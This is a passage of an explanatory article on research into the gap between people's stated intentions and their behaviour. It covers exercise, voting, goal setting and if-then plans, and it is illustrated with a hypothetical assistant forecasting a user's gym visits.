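In 2002, Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour (reported in Sheeran and Webb). For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 across 109 samples with 47,548 people. Intentions therefore explain about 28 percent of the variance in behaviour in the first analysis and 17 percent in the second.

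A correlation is easier to interpret if we ask how often it would lead us to the right answer. Suppose intentions and behaviour both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relation. Among people whose intentions are stronger than the median, the share who also do more than the median person is:

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Arcsin is the inverse sine, in radians. The share is 50 percent, the same as chance, when the correlation is 0, and 100 percent when it is 1. It is about 68 percent for a correlation of 0.53 and about 63 percent for 0.41. These shares are lower than the 71 in 100 given earlier for a correlation of 0.42 because that example used yes-or-no answers. Here we start with finer measurements and then divide people into halves, which discards some information.

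People with very strong intentions are easier to predict. If the correlation between intention and exercise is 0.41, someone whose intention is two standard deviations above average has about an 82 percent chance of exercising more than the median person. Intentions are less predictive for most people, because theirs are closer to average.

Correlations also vary widely between samples. Yang and colleagues found values from −0.04 to 0.77, and estimated that only about 5 percent of the variation between samples was due to chance. The average correlation was 0.53 for university students, 0.41 for schoolchildren and 0.31 for people over 60. It was 0.46 for people with middle incomes and 0.18 for those with low incomes, but the low-income figure comes from just two samples. Poorer people may find the same exercise harder to arrange, so a system that treated missed sessions as a lack of interest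 could misjudge them more often.

### People who intend to act and don't

Researchers measure how many people do what they intended by sorting them into four groups, based on whether they intended to act and whether they acted. *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention–behavior relations and what to do about it* gives two sets of names for these groups, and the table below uses the more common set. The percentages come from Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, which combined ten studies with 3,899 people and counted people as acting if they met public health guidelines for physical activity.

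| | Did not act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Did not intend to act | Disinclined abstainers: 21% | Disinclined actors: 2% |
| Intended to act | Inclined abstainers: 36% | Inclined actors: 42% |

The gap is the share of intenders who don't act:

gap = inclined abstainers ÷ (inclined abstainers + inclined actors)

The gap is the share of intenders who failed to act. From the percentages in the table, it is 36 ÷ (36 + 42), or 46 percent, although Rhodes and de Bruijn's abstract also gives 48 percent in one place. A larger meta-analysis from 2023, with 25 samples and 29,600 people, put the gap at 47.6 percent. Sheeran's 2002 review found almost the same figure for a wider range of behaviour. According to Prestwich (2015), a median of 47 percent of intenders failed to act across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening.

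Readers can easily use the wrong denominator with this table. Rhodes and de Bruijn found that 54 percent of intenders acted, but Conner and Norman (2024), in *Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act?*, cite them as showing that only 42 percent did. The 42 percent figure is the share of all participants who both intended to act and acted. Similarly, Samuelson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-regulatory moderators of the intention–behavior gap in physical activity*, write that roughly 48 percent of people intend to be active but aren't, but that figure is a share of intenders, not of all people.

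Almost all of the mismatch comes from people who intend to act and don't. Only 2 of every 23 people who didn't intend to be active became active enough to meet the guidelines. So if Ana said she didn't intend to go to the gym, the assistant could be fairly confident that she wouldn't go, but if she said she did intend to go, it could be less confident that she would.

The size of the gap depends partly on who counts as an intender. Conner and Norman describe a study of physical activity that measured intentions on a seven-point scale. Of the people who scored 5, 28 percent did the recommended amount, compared with 33 percent of those who scored 6 and 51 percent of those who scored 7. If everyone above the midpoint counts as an intender, 65 percent of intenders fell short, but if only those who scored 7 count, 49 percent did. In *From Intention to Enactment* (2026), a study of Chinese undergraduates,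 more than a third of intenders said they had not followed through.

The 54 percent is the share of people who reached a target, not the share of evenings on which they went, so it is the wrong follow-through rate for Ana in the calculation with Bayes' rule. The intenders also include people who only said what they thought they should, much as people overstate in surveys what they would pay. Using 54 percent would mistakenly put the probability that Ana wants to exercise, given her statement and two visits in ten evenings, at about 23 percent.

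### Whether a stronger intention changes behaviour

Only experiments can show whether intentions cause the behaviour they predict. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by a d of 0.66 and changed behaviour by a d of 0.36. If behaviour is normally distributed in both groups, about 64 percent of the treated people did more than the average member of the comparison group. In exercise experiments that Yang and colleagues cite, the changes were smaller, at 0.45 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour.

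These experiments measure something different from the correlations between intention and behaviour in other studies. They measure the effect of being in the treatment group, and the treatments moved intentions by less than one standard deviation. Psychologists often present the results as a sign that intentions matter less than the correlations suggest. In their 2022 review, Conner and Norman express the experimental effects as correlations of 0.08 to 0.18 and point out that these are much smaller than the 0.40 to 0.48 in other studies.

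It is fairer to compare the actual change in behaviour with the change we would expect if the usual correlation were entirely causal. Raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations would then raise behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35 standard deviations, which is almost exactly what Webb and Sheeran found. For exercise, the expected change is 0.41 × 0.45, or 0.18, and the actual change was 0.15. So the experiments give little reason to think the causal effect is much weaker than the correlation.

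The effect of intentions on behaviour may be weaker than these experiments suggest, because a treatment can also change behaviour in other ways. A session with a trainer might strengthen someone's intention to exercise but also teach her how to use the machines, and some of the change in her behaviour would then come from what she learned. Webb and Sheeran also included only experiments in which the treatment strengthened intentions, so their result doesn't show how often such treatments work.

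Even a reliable average effect may be a poor guide to which treatment works best. Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, criticise a study of nearly 8,000 people that compared ways of encouraging climate action by their effects on intentions. They argue that nobody has shown that the treatments with the largest effects on intentions also have the largest effects on behaviour. One treatment might get more people to say they will join a protest, while another gets more people to turn up. The same problem would arise if the designers of Ana's assistant chose between reminders by asking users how much each one made them want to exercise.

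### What strengthens the link and what weakens it

The best sign that people will carry out an intention is that it stays the same over time. Researchers measure this by asking the same question twice, weeks or months apart. Across seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman describe in their 2022 review, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for those with unstable ones. By the formula above, among people with above-median intentions, about 70 percent of the stable group would be more active than the median person, compared with 59 percent of the unstable group.

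Part of this result is nearly true by definition. If someone changes her mind after the survey and acts on her new intention, researchers will record a gap. Some of the intention–behaviour gap therefore comes from outdated survey answers rather than weak will.

Measured stability also depends on when researchers ask. Ana says five every Sunday, so a researcher who surveyed her on two Sundays would call her intention stable. If the researcher asked on Sunday and again on Wednesday evening, it might look very unstable.

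People are also more likely to act on their intentions to exercise when they are committed, have no conflicting goals, enjoy exercise, expect to regret not acting, and see exercise as part of who they are, according to a review by Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022), *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* Sheeran and Webb think many such factors work by making intentions more stable, but they add an exception for identity. If other people notice an intention that supports someone's image of herself, she may feel she already is that kind of person and do less. For example, Ana could get some of the satisfaction of getting fit by telling everyone at work about her plan, without doing the exercise.

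Experimental research described in Conner and Norman's 2022 review found that asking people how much they would regret not acting made their intentions better predictors of their recorded use of a sports centre. This happened only when the regret question came before the intention question, which suggests that thinking about regret changed the intention itself. In another experiment, on conflicting goals, people who prioritised one or two of their intended activities did more of those without doing less of the others.

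Forgetting weakens the link between intention and action. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8 percent of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay. When the researchers also divided participants' attention, 24 percent forgot. People also miss brief opportunities, fail to prepare, or have second thoughts. They often avoid checking their progress, which Sheeran and Webb call "the ostrich problem", perhaps because they would rather not know how far behind they are.

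When people have little experience of a behaviour, more experience makes their intentions better predictors of what they do, probably because they know what they are committing themselves to. After a certain point, more experience makes their intentions worse predictors, because people begin to act automatically when they are in the usual place at the usual time. Someone who has gone to the gym every Monday for years may go without intending to, and someone who always sits on the sofa after work may do so despite planning to do something else. Habit can also support an intention. The undergraduates in *From Intention to Enactment* followed through more often when exercise was already automatic for them.

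A meta-analysis of the gap counts every failure to act the same way, whatever the reason. But if Ana planned to go to the gym and forgot, we learn much less about what she wants than if she changed her mind.

### Self-reports and records

Many studies ask people what they intend to do and later ask them what they did. Relying on self-reports can make intentions look more accurate than they are, since someone who remembers saying she would exercise may want to appear consistent. In one meta-analysis that Conner and Norman cite in their 2022 review, intentions and perceived control together explained 26 percent of the variance in physical activity when people reported their own activity, but 12 percent when researchers measured it objectively. For a wider range of behaviour, the figures were 31 and 20 percent.

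False reporting may not explain the whole difference. A wrist motion sensor records someone's walk to the bus as well as her exercise class, so it may match a question about exercise less closely than her own account does. Random measurement error also weakens correlations, though probably not by much. Correcting for it raised one average correlation from 0.40 to 0.43.

In a 2024 paper, Conner and Norman asked 392 student members of a university sports centre whether they would exercise there at least three times a week over the next few months. They counted the students' visits over the following two weeks using the centre's swipe-card records rather than self-reports or motion sensors. Intentions and visits had a correlation of 0.44, slightly higher than the average Yang and colleagues found for exercise. This suggests that intentions can predict recorded behaviour fairly well when the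 question names the place and the action.

The 127 students with the strongest intentions went to the gym 2.91 times a week on average, almost the three times they had said they would. But the standard deviation was 2.64, so some must have gone far less often and others far more. A gym manager could use their answers to decide how many staff to hire, but an assistant that used them to plan for one student at a time would often be wrong.

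Stated intentions look less reliable when checked against voting records. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared what people said before American elections with official records of who voted. As expected, many people who said they would vote didn't, but many who said they wouldn't vote did. In a working-paper version, which used phone surveys of 29,403 people across three elections, between 29 and 56 percent of those who said they wouldn't vote did so. Records of past voting predicted turnout substantially better than people's own predictions. People's memories of whether they had voted in one past election predicted it as well as their predictions did.

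This is very different from exercise, where hardly anyone without an intention met the guidelines. Voting takes much less effort than months of exercise, and family, friends and campaigners may persuade people at the last minute. Actual voters were also older, more partisan and more likely to be white than non-voters, but people who said they would vote differed little from those who said they wouldn't. A system that relied on these statements would therefore misjudge who votes, and a larger survey wouldn't help because the errors follow a pattern.

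Some researchers doubt the voting records, because a survey respondent who voted will look like a non-voter if a clerk or computer fails to match them to the voter file. In 2011, Berent, Krosnick and Lupia argued that what people report about their own voting is no less accurate than the records. *Validation: What Big Data Reveal about Survey Misreporting and the Real Electorate* presents evidence against this, finding that the same types of people misreport across different surveys and matching procedures, and that faulty records don't explain the pattern. Failed matches could explain why some people who said they would vote seem not to have done so, but not why so many who said they wouldn't vote appear in the records as voters.

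### Why group averages may not describe Ana

The correlations so far show that people with stronger intentions tend to do more than people with weaker ones, but not whether any one person does more in the weeks when her own intention is stronger. Jekauc and colleagues argue that psychologists have often treated these as the same question.

Suppose three people rate their intention to go to the gym each week, and we count their visits. Each cell gives the intention first and then the visits:

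| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Eva | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 5, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Finn | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 7, 4 | 6, 5 |

The correlation between people's average intentions and their average visits is 1, because Finn intends to go the most and goes the most. But each person goes less often in the weeks when they intend to go more, so the correlation within each person is −1. Perhaps they resolve to do better whenever work gets busy, and then have no time to go.

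This example is extreme, but real relationships can reverse too. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 adults in which healthier people were more active than less healthy people, yet individuals tended to become more active after their own health declined. In one study they report, about half of the variance in people's intentions to be active came from day-to-day changes within the same person, as did more than three-quarters of the variance in their daily activity. A questionnaire given only once cannot measure these changes.

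Jekauc and colleagues propose repeatedly asking people whether they intend to do something on a specific occasion, such as go to a fitness class on Friday, and then checking whether they do it. Samuelson and colleagues did something similar but asked about much shorter periods. They recruited young American adults who were active enough or planned to be, gave them smartwatches that measured movement, and sent questions to their phones throughout the day during four-day periods spread over a year. About a third of the time, the questions included whether they were going to walk or exercise in the next hour. The analysis covered 20,491 answers from 228 people.

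In the hour after people said yes, they moved about 50 percent more than in the hour after they said no (14.3 units a minute compared with 9.53). These averages mix differences between people with changes in the same person, but in a separate analysis, people also moved more when they were more likely than usual to say yes. So a person's momentary intentions predict what they do next, at least over an hour. But some answers may be closer to reports than to intentions, as when someone putting on her coat to catch a bus says she is about to walk. The researchers also left out about 47 percent of the responses, in which people said they hadn't thought about it, were still deciding or were already exercising.

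Samuelson and colleagues found signs that intentions predicted movement better among people who were worse at managing their own behaviour, the opposite of what they had expected. For example, intentions were better predictors for people who seldom rewarded themselves for exercising, and at moments when a person felt less focused than usual. The study made 34 such comparisons, so some of these results may be due to chance, and Samuelson and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

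The gap may also look smaller when measured day by day. In *Positive associations between day-level physical activity and healthy eating* (2026), people on a health promotion course rated each day how active they intended to be the next day, and later how active they had been. Their intentions exceeded their behaviour on 59 percent of days, but the average shortfall was only about 10 points on a scale with a midpoint of 50. By contrast, Samuelson and colleagues cite studies of people who weren't meeting activity guidelines, in which a gap appeared 80 to 85 percent of the times researchers asked.

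An assistant could in principle measure the link between intention and action for Ana alone by comparing what she says each Sunday with what she does that week. This won't work if she always says she'll go five times, because an intention that never changes, however sincere, can't explain why she goes three times one week and once the next. The assistant would learn more by asking her each morning about that evening.

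### When asking changes what people do

Asking people about an intention often changes their behaviour, contrary to the assumption behind all these studies. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests that compared people who answered such questions with people who didn't. Being asked increased the behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations (d = 0.24), so about 59 percent of those asked would do more than the average person who wasn't. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 percent. The true effect may be smaller, because Wood and colleagues used only published tests and journals tend to publish positive results more readily.

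Psychologists call this the question–behaviour effect, and they disagree about why it happens. A question may bring people's attitudes to mind, so that they act on them more. It may make people uncomfortable that they don't do what they think they should. Or it may lead them to imagine the action, which then feels more natural when the opportunity comes. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations, though they had to test them indirectly, for example by having raters judge how uncomfortable a question was likely to make people. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviour, and among students.

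This doesn't necessarily inflate the correlation between intentions and behaviour. If a question made everyone go to the gym once more, the people with the strongest intentions would still go most often, and the correlation would stay the same. It would rise if the question encouraged people who wanted to go and discouraged those who didn't. Wood and colleagues report some evidence for this, describing studies in which questions had a stronger effect on people with favourable attitudes, and some in which people with unfavourable attitudes did less after being asked.

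An assistant that asked Ana every morning whether she would go to the gym would make better forecasts, and the question might also get her to go more often. But if she then went four times, the assistant couldn't tell how often she would have gone without being asked. It could find out by asking only on randomly chosen mornings and comparing how often she went on days with and without the question, although a question on Monday may still affect whether she goes on Tuesday.

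### Whether "modest" is a fair word

Dablander and colleagues call the relationship between intentions and behaviour "poor", noting that intentions explain only about 18 to 28 percent of the variance in behaviour. In one of their examples from climate research, only 12.8 percent of households that intended to take measures against heat stress did so. In another, 52 percent of almost 16,000 young people said they would take part in protests, but Dablander and colleagues estimate from their own experience that attendance is at least a thousand times smaller. That estimate is only an impression, but even if turnout were much larger, most of these intentions would remain unfulfilled.

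Protesting and adapting a home take more effort than many of the behaviours psychologists study, and intentions generally predict difficult behaviour less well. Intentions in general predict behaviour better than the word "poor" suggests. Sheeran's average correlation of 0.53 is large by Cohen's labels, and Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes, social norms, beliefs about risk or personality do. When intentions explain a low share of the variance, this is partly because behaviour also depends on illness, weather and other people, which no question about intentions could measure.

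"Modest" is a fair description of how much one person's stated intention reveals about what they will do. If an assistant used each person's intention to guess whether they would exercise more or less than the median person, a correlation of 0.41 to 0.53 would mean it was wrong about roughly one person in three. Stable intentions to do a specific thing at a specific time predict action better than "modest" suggests, while intentions to do something as demanding as going to a protest predict it less well. Ana's plan to go to the gym on five evenings specifies the place but not the days, and we don't know whether her intention is stable because nobody has yet asked her midweek if she still intends to go.

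## Whether setting a goal changes what people do

If asking Ana about the gym can get her to go more often, setting herself a goal of five evenings may too. Suppose she would go once in ten evenings without a goal, and goes twice because she has one. The goal is then partly a cause of her visits, and an assistant would be wrong to dismiss it as idle talk. If the assistant lowered her target to two to match her record, she might drop back to one visit, and the assistant would take this as further evidence that she didn't want to go.

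### Specific and difficult goals

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed goal-setting theory from experiments on how well people perform tasks at work. Its two main requirements, as Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017) summarise them in *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, are that a goal be specific and that it be harder than what the person usually achieves. A runner who wants to take seven seconds off her time on a hill has a specific goal, but one who decides to do her best doesn't, because she can count almost any time as her best. In earlier meta-analyses, people with specific goals outperformed people with vague goals or none by d = 0.42 to 0.56, and people with difficult goals outperformed people with easy ones by d = 0.44 to 0.82.

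Locke and Latham think goals direct people's attention, increase their effort, keep them going longer and lead them to look for better methods. A goal of five evenings at the gym might get Ana to turn down a dinner, push herself to go when she is tired, carry on into the second week and look for a gym closer to work. They predict that a goal will help more if she is committed to it, has the ability and time to reach it, and gets feedback on her progress. It should also help more with simple tasks, since extra effort is less useful to someone who doesn't know how to do the task.

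### What the meta-analyses found

Epton and colleagues combined 384 tests of goal setting, covering 16,523 people, all from randomised experiments in which the two groups differed only in whether they were set a goal. Setting a goal had an effect on behaviour of d = 0.34, which means about 63 percent of people with a goal would do more than the average person without one. This is close to the 0.36 from experiments that strengthened people's intentions. The effect was 0.45 for difficult goals and 0.25 for both easy and moderate ones.

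Most of these experiments were very different from Ana's situation. About half used mental tasks, such as completing a maze in a set number of moves, and the average follow-up was only two weeks. Someone else set the goal in about three-quarters of the tests, and participants set their own in only 18 percent. The 21 tests of health goals gave a d of 0.44. For physical activity, *The effectiveness of multi-component goal setting interventions* reports a d of 0.55 across 45 articles, but the programmes it covers could include other techniques, so goals may not account for the whole effect.

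The evidence on the theory's conditions, feedback and commitment, is mixed. In earlier experiments, people did better with goals and feedback than with goals alone (d = 0.56 to 0.63). But when Epton and colleagues combined 25 tests that compared goals plus feedback with neither, the average effect was 0.01. The effect was also smaller when experiments added a technique to strengthen commitment (0.20) than when they set goals alone. These results come from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways, so they don't show that feedback or commitment makes goals less effective.

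Research on monitoring is more favourable to feedback. In one experiment, dieters ate fewer chocolates when they left the wrappers on the table than when they put them in a half-full bin, presumably because they could see how many they had eaten. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, combined 138 randomised studies that got people to keep track of their progress, for example with a diary or a pedometer. Keeping track brought people closer to their goals (d = 0.40). The true effect is probably smaller, because better studies tended to find smaller effects. The effect was 0.33 in studies with at least 35 people in each group, and a correction for missing studies reduced the overall figure to 0.19.

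What people monitored also mattered:

| What people monitored | Effect on behaviour (d) | Effect on outcomes (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as snacking | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Outcomes, such as weight | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The two smaller effects could be due to chance. Harkin and colleagues suggest that people can reach an outcome in several ways, so someone who weighs herself every day might eat a smaller lunch and snack as much as before. If Ana wants to go to the gym more often, she should probably count her visits rather than weigh herself. Monitoring also worked better when people did it in public (0.55) than in private (0.19), so she might do better still if she shared the count with a friend.

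### Goals for grades and goals for practice

Epton and colleagues combined 384 tests, but only 69 of them had at least 35 people in each group. Large experiments that follow people for months are therefore a useful check on their result.

In *Using Goals to Motivate College Students*, Clark, Gill and colleagues (2018) report two experiments with almost 4,000 students on an introductory economics course at an American university. In the first, they asked a random half of the students to set goals for their course grade or exam scores. In the second, with later students, they asked half to decide how many practice exams they would take before each of three real exams, up to five each time. The students chose their own goals and got reminders of them.

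| | Goals for grades or scores | Goals for practice exams |
|---|---|---|
| Average goal | 89.5 out of 100 | 4.05 out of 5 |
| Average result | 78.4 | 3.14 |
| Share of goals reached | 24% | 53% |
| Effect on course marks | Small and statistically insignificant | About 0.07 standard deviations |

Students who set practice goals took about 9.1 practice exams during the course, compared with 8.6 for those who didn't, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. The improvement in marks is less certain, and Clark and colleagues call it only marginally significant in the version they published in 2020. Almost all the benefit went to men, who took about one extra practice exam. For women, the effects on both practice and marks were close to zero.

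Asking students to set grade goals barely raised their marks. Among students who had such goals, those who set higher ones got better marks, with a correlation of 0.20 even after Clark and colleagues allowed for differences such as earlier test scores. This was probably because students who expected to do well aimed higher, and would have done well anyway. Anyone who looked only at these students could have wrongly concluded that setting goals raised their marks.

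A smaller experiment had produced much more encouraging results. In 2010, Morisano and colleagues asked 45 struggling students at McGill University to spend about two hours writing about their goals and how to reach them. Their average grade rose from 2.25 to 2.91 on the university's scale, or about 0.7 standard deviations, while 40 students in a comparison group didn't improve.

Dobronyi, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic (2019), in *Goal Setting, Academic Reminders, and College Success*, tested a similar exercise on about 1,400 students at a suburban campus of the University of Toronto. Some students wrote about the future they wanted, chose specific goals, planned how to reach them and set benchmarks to check their progress. Others did a shorter version with a lesson on the value of effort. Half of each group could also get reminders by email or text message. A comparison group took a personality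 test instead. Neither version improved grades or made students more likely to return for a second year, with or without reminders. Average first-year marks were 0.2 points lower in the groups that set goals, give or take about 1.3 points, so a benefit of much more than one point out of 100 is unlikely.

### Why the results differ

Chance may explain much of the difference between the McGill and Toronto results. With groups of 45 and 40 students, an observed effect must be at least about 0.43 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1, a study of that size could find a significant benefit only by greatly overestimating it. The McGill students were also struggling volunteers, who might have had more to gain, but Dobronyi and colleagues found no significant benefit even for students who arrived with the weakest school grades.

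Another possibility is that most students already had goals. In the Toronto comparison group, 56 percent expected to average at least 80, but the group's average mark was about 67. An experiment like this measures the effect of asking people to set a goal, which could be small even if having a goal matters a great deal. Similarly, Ana has already told herself to go five times, so the assistant may not achieve much by asking her to set a goal again.

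The two kinds of goal in Clark and colleagues' experiments may also have worked in different ways. The researchers suggest that students plan to study but, when the time comes, give too much weight to the immediate effort. Falling short of a goal feels like a loss, and wanting to avoid that loss can get them to start studying. We can use invented numbers for Ana to illustrate how this might work.

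Suppose going to the gym on Wednesday costs her 6 units of effort that evening and brings her 10 units of benefit later. On Sunday, when both are in the future, she weighs them equally and wants to go. By Wednesday, she counts later benefits at only half their value:

value of going = 10 ÷ 2 − 6 = −1

value of staying at home = 0

She therefore stays at home. Suppose instead that she has a goal to go that evening, and missing it would feel like an immediate loss of 2. Staying at home is then worth −2, so she goes.

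A goal to lower her blood pressure by spring would motivate her much less. Missing it might feel just as bad, but she wouldn't feel it until spring, so on Wednesday the loss counts as only 1. If one gym visit reduces her chance of missing the goal by 10 percentage points, the goal adds only 0.1 to the value of going, which isn't enough to make her go. Clark and colleagues think goals for grades have the same two weaknesses, because students get their grades later and can't be sure what they will be. They add that students may be wrong about which kinds of study will raise their grades. Goals for practice exams avoid this problem if the teacher has chosen a useful task.

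Other evidence suggests that goals have the most effect on the outcomes they target. In Epton and colleagues' meta-analysis, the effect was 0.37 when researchers measured what the goal was about and 0.18 when they measured something only indirectly related. In *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport*, a meta-analysis of 27 studies, goals about how to carry out an action had the largest effect on performance (d = 1.36). The Toronto exercise covered students' careers, families and social lives, so it may have had little to do with their next economics assignment.

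This explanation is plausible, but Clark and colleagues didn't design their experiments to compare the two kinds of goal. The students came from different years, and those with grade goals had to download their practice exams instead of taking them online. Even a goal about a specific task can leave open when to start, unlike the if-then plans that Gollwitzer and Oettingen recommend in *Planning Promotes Goal Striving*.

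### Aiming high on purpose

People often set goals they don't reach, and this may be part of how the goals work. Sheeran and Webb describe research by Zhang and Fishbach (2010), who found that people can use optimistic goals for self-control when they face obstacles. People put more effort into optimistic goals than realistic ones, and perform better as a result.

An optimistic goal can therefore widen the gap between intention and behaviour while getting people to do more. If Ana aims to exercise on two evenings but manages only one, she misses her goal by one. If she aims for five and manages two, she misses by three but exercises twice as often. A researcher who measured only the shortfall would conclude that the higher goal had made things worse.

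The students with practice goals also aimed too high. They planned about four practice exams before each real one and took about three. Setting goals still increased how much they practised, as students without goals took about 2.9. The experiment doesn't show whether more modest goals would have worked as well, because students chose their own.

If Ana uses her target in this way, she may say "five evenings" to get herself to the gym, even if she doesn't expect or want to go that often. She might be happy with three visits but say five because she knows that aiming for three would get her there only once. An assistant that planned for five visits would then overestimate what she wants, but if it cut her target to three, she might go less often than she wants. It would do better to ask her separately what she is aiming for, what she expects to do and what she would be satisfied with.

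But a high target isn't always deliberate. Students routinely underestimate how long their coursework will take, and Ana may simply have misjudged how tired she will be. Her forecast may help the assistant tell whether she did. If she is aiming for five but expects three, she has probably set the target high on purpose. If she expects five every week and only goes twice, she is more likely to be mistaken, although an optimistic forecast may motivate some people only while they believe it. She can also aim too high. Epton and colleagues warn that goals people have almost no chance of reaching may reduce what they achieve, though only ten of the tests they collected used such goals.

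### When goals distort effort

In the 2009 article "Goals Gone Wild", the management researcher Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues argued that goals can make people neglect whatever the goal leaves out, take bad risks and cheat. They gave the example of the American retailer Sears, which set its car-repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour. Staff responded by overcharging customers and making unnecessary repairs. Ana's goal could have milder effects of this kind. She might go to the gym for ten minutes just to add to her count, or give up her Saturday swim because it doesn't count.

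Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied too heavily on anecdotes, and that researchers already knew about many of the pitfalls. They were right that a few company scandals can't show how often goals do harm, or whether the goals were to blame rather than poor supervision. But some of the evidence is experimental. In a 2004 study by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, people who had just missed a specific goal in a word game were more likely to overstate their results than people who were only trying to do their best. Monitoring can also backfire. Harkin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who tracked their sun exposure with a meter spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn than people who didn't.

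The meta-analyses don't show how common such harms are, because most of the experiments measured the behaviour the goal targeted and not what people neglected in order to reach it. Ana's assistant is particularly likely to miss these harms if it records only gym visits. It would count a week of five ten-minute visits as a success, even if she had exercised more in the week when she went twice and swam on Saturday.

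## Whether if-then plans help people do what they intend

Ana's goal of five evenings doesn't specify which evenings she will go to the gym or what she will do when she finishes work tired. She could settle both with an if-then plan, which psychologists also call an implementation intention, such as "If I leave the office on Tuesday, then I will walk straight to the gym." The plan doesn't give her a new reason to exercise, shorten the walk, or make resting at home less appealing.

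If she went more often after making the plan, we would have an argument for believing what she says. The plan added no motive, so she must already have wanted to go, and on some of her evenings at home she had failed to do what she intended. The argument works only if plans change what people do without making them want it more or feel pushed into it.

### How a plan is supposed to work

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced the idea of if-then plans in 1993. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), a person who makes such a plan lets a particular situation trigger the action.

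*Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* divides the mechanism into two steps. Once Ana has made her plan, the situation in the "if" part comes to mind more easily, so she notices it sooner. She also links that situation in memory to the action in the "then" part, so she starts the action with little thought. Without a plan, she could leave the office on Tuesday thinking about dinner and forget the gym. Even if she remembered, she would still have to decide whether she felt up to going. With the plan, walking out of the door should remind her of the gym and start her on her way before she considers whether to go.

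Some laboratory experiments support this account. Chou's *Implementation Intentions* describes research from 2001 in which people responded to a cue while doing a second, demanding task. Those who had made an if-then plan responded faster than those who had only a goal, and did no worse on the second task. If plans worked by getting people to think harder about their goals, the second task should have removed this advantage. But these experiments measured how quickly people responded, and exercise takes much longer than pressing a button. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* points out that a cue can prompt someone to open their notes, but they still have to study them.

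Psychologists in this field generally hold that plans leave motivation largely unchanged. *The Best Laid Plans* describes them as helping people start a response efficiently rather than making them keener on the goal, and *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* explains that they should change behaviour without strengthening intentions first. In the experiments collected in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, behaviour changed by a little over half as much as intentions did. At that rate, if plans worked by strengthening intentions, they would have to strengthen them by a d of about 0.5 to change behaviour by 0.27, the average in the largest meta-analysis. Researchers who measured intentions before and after people made their plans would almost certainly notice a rise of that size.

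In most of the studies in the first large meta-analysis, people in the comparison group had set themselves the same goal and differed only in having no plan for it. This helps to separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the goal.

### An early trial with medical records

The Behavioral Scientist describes a trial on cervical screening that Sheeran and Orbell published in 2000. It involved 114 women at a rural medical practice in England who had returned a questionnaire. The researchers asked one group to decide on a time, a place and a way of booking their appointment. According to the practice's medical records, 92 percent of this group went for screening within three months of their invitation, compared with 69 percent of the control group.

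About 31 in 100 women missed screening without a plan, compared with 8 in 100 with one, so roughly three-quarters of the women who would have missed screening attended because they planned. The true effect could be much smaller, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 to 37 percentage points if the two groups were about the same size.

Only half of the women who received the questionnaire returned it, and both groups were already highly motivated, so we can learn little from the result about women who don't want screening. The argument about Ana, though, requires motivated participants. Almost a third of the control group missed their screening despite being keen to go, and a few written details seem to have been enough to get most such women to attend. A system with only the control group's records could have mistaken those absences for reluctance.

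### The meta-analyses and what they leave out

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. The average effect was d = 0.65, which means that about 74 percent of people with an if-then plan would do better than the average person without one. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests. The average effect was 0.27 for plans meant to change behaviour and higher, up to 0.66, for plans meant to change thinking or feelings.

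| | Number of tests | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 meta-analysis | 94 | 0.65 |
| 2025 meta-analysis, all outcomes | 642 | 0.36 |
| 2025 meta-analysis, behaviour only | 301 | 0.27 |
| 2025, all outcomes, milder correction for publication bias | 642 | 0.35 |
| 2025, all outcomes, stricter correction | 642 | 0.15 |

Small samples probably explain some of the fall in the estimated effect since 2006. The 94 early tests averaged about 85 participants. If the true effect were 0.27, only about one in four tests of that size would produce a statistically significant result, and every significant result would overstate the effect. If journals mostly published significant results, the average published effect would be far too high.

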